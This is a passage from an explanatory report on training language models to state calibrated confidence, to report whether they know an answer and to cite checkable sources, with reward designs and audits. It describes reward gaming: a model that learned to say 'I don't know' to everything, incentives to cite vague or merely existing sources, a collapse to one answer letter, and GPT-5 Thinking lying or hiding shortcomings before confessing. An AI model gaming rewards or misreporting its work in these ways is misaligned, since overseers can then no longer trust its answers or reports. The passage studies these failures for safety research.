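| Damani, average of six unfamiliar sets | 0.54 | 0.68 | 40 | 21 |

The trivia result is the most relevant to recalled facts. Before training, the model's confidence scores were only slightly informative. Afterwards, they predicted accuracy better than agreement between repeated answers (0.82), the probability of the answer's wording (0.78) or a classifier trained on the model's activations (0.82). The model was right 63% of the time both before and after, so the scores did not improve because its answers changed. The comparison with other measures tests each one separately, so it doesn't show how much the trained scores would add to the others.

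The improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions but was smaller. On the common-sense questions, the scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones but no better calibrated. The activation classifier did worse than the trained scores on both unfamiliar sets, with an AUROC of 0.54 on common sense and 0.55 on the medical exam. Both tests were multiple-choice, and Damani's six sets mix recall with calculation, so neither study gives a figure for recalling unfamiliar kinds of facts.

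Damani and colleagues also trained a version of their model with a reward only for right answers. Its confidence predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The untrained model's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.54, but rewarding honest confidence raised it.

### Explanations trained alongside confidence

In Damani and colleagues' method, the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. The reward depends only on the answer and the score, so making the analysis more impressive doesn't raise the reward, though making it more useful may, if that leads to a better score. They suggest that this written reflection is one reason the improvement carried over to other questions.

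SaySelf, a method that Tianyang Xu and colleagues published in 2024, trains the explanation more directly. It samples several responses to each question, and another language model summarises where they disagree. The model being trained learns to write such summaries to explain its own uncertainty. Asked when hafnium was discovered, it might write that it is unsure whether the year was 1911 or 1923. According to Tan and colleagues, a second training stage improves the stated confidence with a reward based on squared error.

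These explanations have a better basis than an ordinary justification because they start from disagreement between samples, which is already a fairly good sign of error. They could also be more specific than a single number, for example by showing that the discoverers' names are reliable but the year is not. But like other methods based on repeated answers, they can miss an error that the model makes every time. And if the second stage rewards only the number, it does nothing to keep the explanation accurate.

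### Teaching a model to report whether it knows

A reader may find "I know this" easier to use than a probability. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small models to report whether they knew an answer. They asked each trivia question in one conversation, then used a separate conversation to ask whether the model knew the answer. The second conversation didn't include the model's answer, so the model couldn't simply judge whether that answer looked plausible.

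The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for correctly reporting, with "yes" or "no", whether its answer was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning is awkward here because the reward depends on two separate conversations. Park and colleagues instead made many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters, and scored every copy on both tasks. They then moved the original model's parameters towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeated the process.

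One can calculate from their published figures how often each model claimed to know the answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Model | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Likelihood ratio of "yes" | Likelihood ratio of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before training | 58% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after training | 58% | 23% | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 95% | 77% | 1.2 | 0.20 |

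After training, the small Qwen model claimed to know the answer as often as before when it was right, but less than half as often when it was wrong. A "yes" was then about 2.5 times as likely when the model was right as when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio close to the 2.6 for "remember" judgments in people. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered far more of the questions correctly, but it claimed to know the answer to most of those it got wrong. This made its "yes" almost uninformative, though on the rare occasions when it said "no", that was strong evidence that its answer was wrong.

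The improvement carried over to three other sets of questions and to a single prompt that allowed the model to answer "I don't know". To test whether the model was just recognising familiar topics, Park and colleagues first taught it half of a set of facts about fictional events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to report its knowledge. They measured how well its "yes" and "no" reports separated right answers from wrong ones, with zero meaning the reports were uninformative. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.65 on the fictional facts and from 0.20 to 0.93 on trivia.

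This partly answers Xiao and colleagues' objection that models have no private information about their own accuracy. Information about which questions are generally hard would help little with fictional facts, because accuracy depended on which facts this particular model had learned. However, Park and colleagues did not ask a second model to predict the first one's success, so the result doesn't show that the model had information about its own accuracy that an outsider could not have worked out.

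Park and colleagues also tested rewarding only the report. The model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question and then correctly report that it didn't know. Slower training prevented this complete collapse, but accuracy still fell from 43% to 36%. Awarding a separate point for a right answer removed the advantage of failing on purpose.

Training can greatly improve a model's calibration while barely improving how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. An existing method for training calibrated confidence reduced the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's calibration error from 73 to 2 percentage points, but raised its AUROC, which measures this separation, only from 0.60 to 0.64. Park and colleagues' method raised it to 0.75. A developer who monitored only calibration could therefore overestimate how much more useful confidence had become for finding errors.

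### Betting on a source

Stated confidence can survive being rewarded because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. A similar reward could apply to sources. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a citation that checks out, loses 3 points for one that doesn't, and gets nothing if it names no source. If it believes that the citation has a probability *s* of checking out, it expects to earn

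*s* − 3(1 − *s*) = 4*s* − 3.

This is positive only when *s* is above 75%, and a different penalty would change that threshold. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to answers. Tan and colleagues explain that a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t*, so a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3.

Such a reward would discourage the model from inventing references, but whether it made citations a sign of true answers would depend on what "checks out" means. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that Coster and Hevesy discovered hafnium and a 50% chance that Urbain did. It is 95% sure that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has an accurate article on hafnium, and 95% sure that Urbain published an announcement in 1911 claiming the discovery.

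| Answer and citation | What the grader checks | Chance of passing | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer, citing the *Britannica* | The work exists | 95% | +0.80 |
| Either answer, citing the *Britannica* | The work supports the answer | 47.5% | −1.10 |
| Urbain, citing his announcement | The work supports the answer | 95% | +0.80 |
| Urbain, citing his announcement | The work supports the answer and the answer is true | 47.5% | −1.10 |

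If the grader checks only that the cited work exists, the model should cite the *Britannica* however unsure it is about the discoverer. Checking that the work supports the answer removes that incentive, but the model can still earn points by citing Urbain's mistaken announcement for the mistaken answer, because it can be confident in a source without being confident in the fact. Only checking that the answer is also correct makes the reward depend on both, and that requires a grader who knows the right answer.

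Even a grader who checks for support may encourage vague citations. If a model assigns an 80% probability to the exact journal article supporting its answer, citing that article has an expected score of 0.20 points. If it assigns a 99% probability to some general history of chemistry supporting the answer, citing the history instead has an expected score of 0.96. The history may be a good source, but it could be cited for thousands of other answers and is much harder for a reader to check.

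The reward could allow for this by giving fewer points for a vague source. If the general history earned only 0.1 points when correct but still lost 3 when wrong, its expected reward would fall to about 0.07, and the article would be the better choice. The difficulty is making the difference between sources large enough to favor the article without encouraging models to guess at exact pages.

A model could also give two probabilities, one that its answer is true and one that the source supports it, with a squared-error penalty for each. It could then name an article it only partly recalls without overstating its confidence in the citation. For example, it might give 90% for the discoverers but only 40% for the reference. This would be more informative than a missing citation, which could result from either low confidence in the fact or failure to recall the source. Training models to connect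 facts with document titles could make the second probability more useful.

### Remedies against gaming

The oldest remedy is to reward a model for citing sources that support its answer, as well as for citing sources that exist, though this has mainly been tried with models that search. In 2022 DeepMind used rewards based on human judgments to train a model called GopherCite to answer questions with quotations from documents it had found. People rated its responses as good and well supported for 80% of one set of factual questions. But on questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the researchers found that an answer could have supporting evidence and still be false.

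The grader would have to find a work cited from memory before checking it. Automatic checks are cheaper than human ones, but their mistakes carry over into any reward based on them. A model rewarded by a check as unreliable as the one in *Cited but Unused* could learn to give citations that pass the check without supporting the answer.

Ellinger and Groh's training on dates and places came close to penalizing vagueness, but in answers rather than sources. Extending the penalty to sources seems to be only a proposal so far.

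Developers have also tried rewarding the answer and the report separately. Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept the answer fixed while they trained the confidence score. OpenAI applied a similar principle to longer reports in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After GPT-5 Thinking responded to a request, the researchers asked it for a "confession", a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept it from affecting the original response's score, so the model could admit a fault without lowering that score.

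When GPT-5 Thinking had lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in its confession, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. For recalled facts, this training could lead a model to admit that it had made up a reference. It is less likely to help when the model believes a false fact, because an honest confession would repeat the mistake. The training also depends on a grader who can recognise an honest confession, so the problem becomes checking the confession rather than the answer.

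A developer could also keep one measure out of training and use it to audit the rest. For example, the reward might depend on the model's stated confidence, while a separate team asks the model several times who wrote each work it cites. The team would record how often each cue accompanied true and false answers on new questions with known answers. If the model cited sources more often with both, as in the first table, the likelihood ratio for citing a source would fall towards 1, and the team would know that readers should stop relying on that cue.

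For stated reasons, this also seems to be only a proposal, but the dispute over the experiment by Wen and colleagues contains an accidental example. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the reward rose as intended. They discovered the fault because they also checked which option the model chose, which did not affect the reward, and found that about 98% of the answers were the same letter.

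A measure can be poor even if it was never used as a reward. Wen and colleagues applied a classifier to their model's activations, and it did little better than chance at detecting the model's errors, although it had been almost perfect at detecting deliberately planted faults in another model's programs. A separate model might do better at some tasks. Xiao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly, and it predicted Llama3.1-8B's successes on a multiple-choice exam with an AUROC of 0.89. A predictor trained only on Llama's own record scored 0.86.

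A predictor that uses a model's stated reasons to estimate whether a recalled fact is true would suit an audit, because the audit does not reward the model for scoring well. This protection weakens if developers use the results to decide which version of a model to release, since repeatedly choosing the version with the best score favours models that happen to score well. Auditors would therefore occasionally have to test the predictor against newly checked facts.
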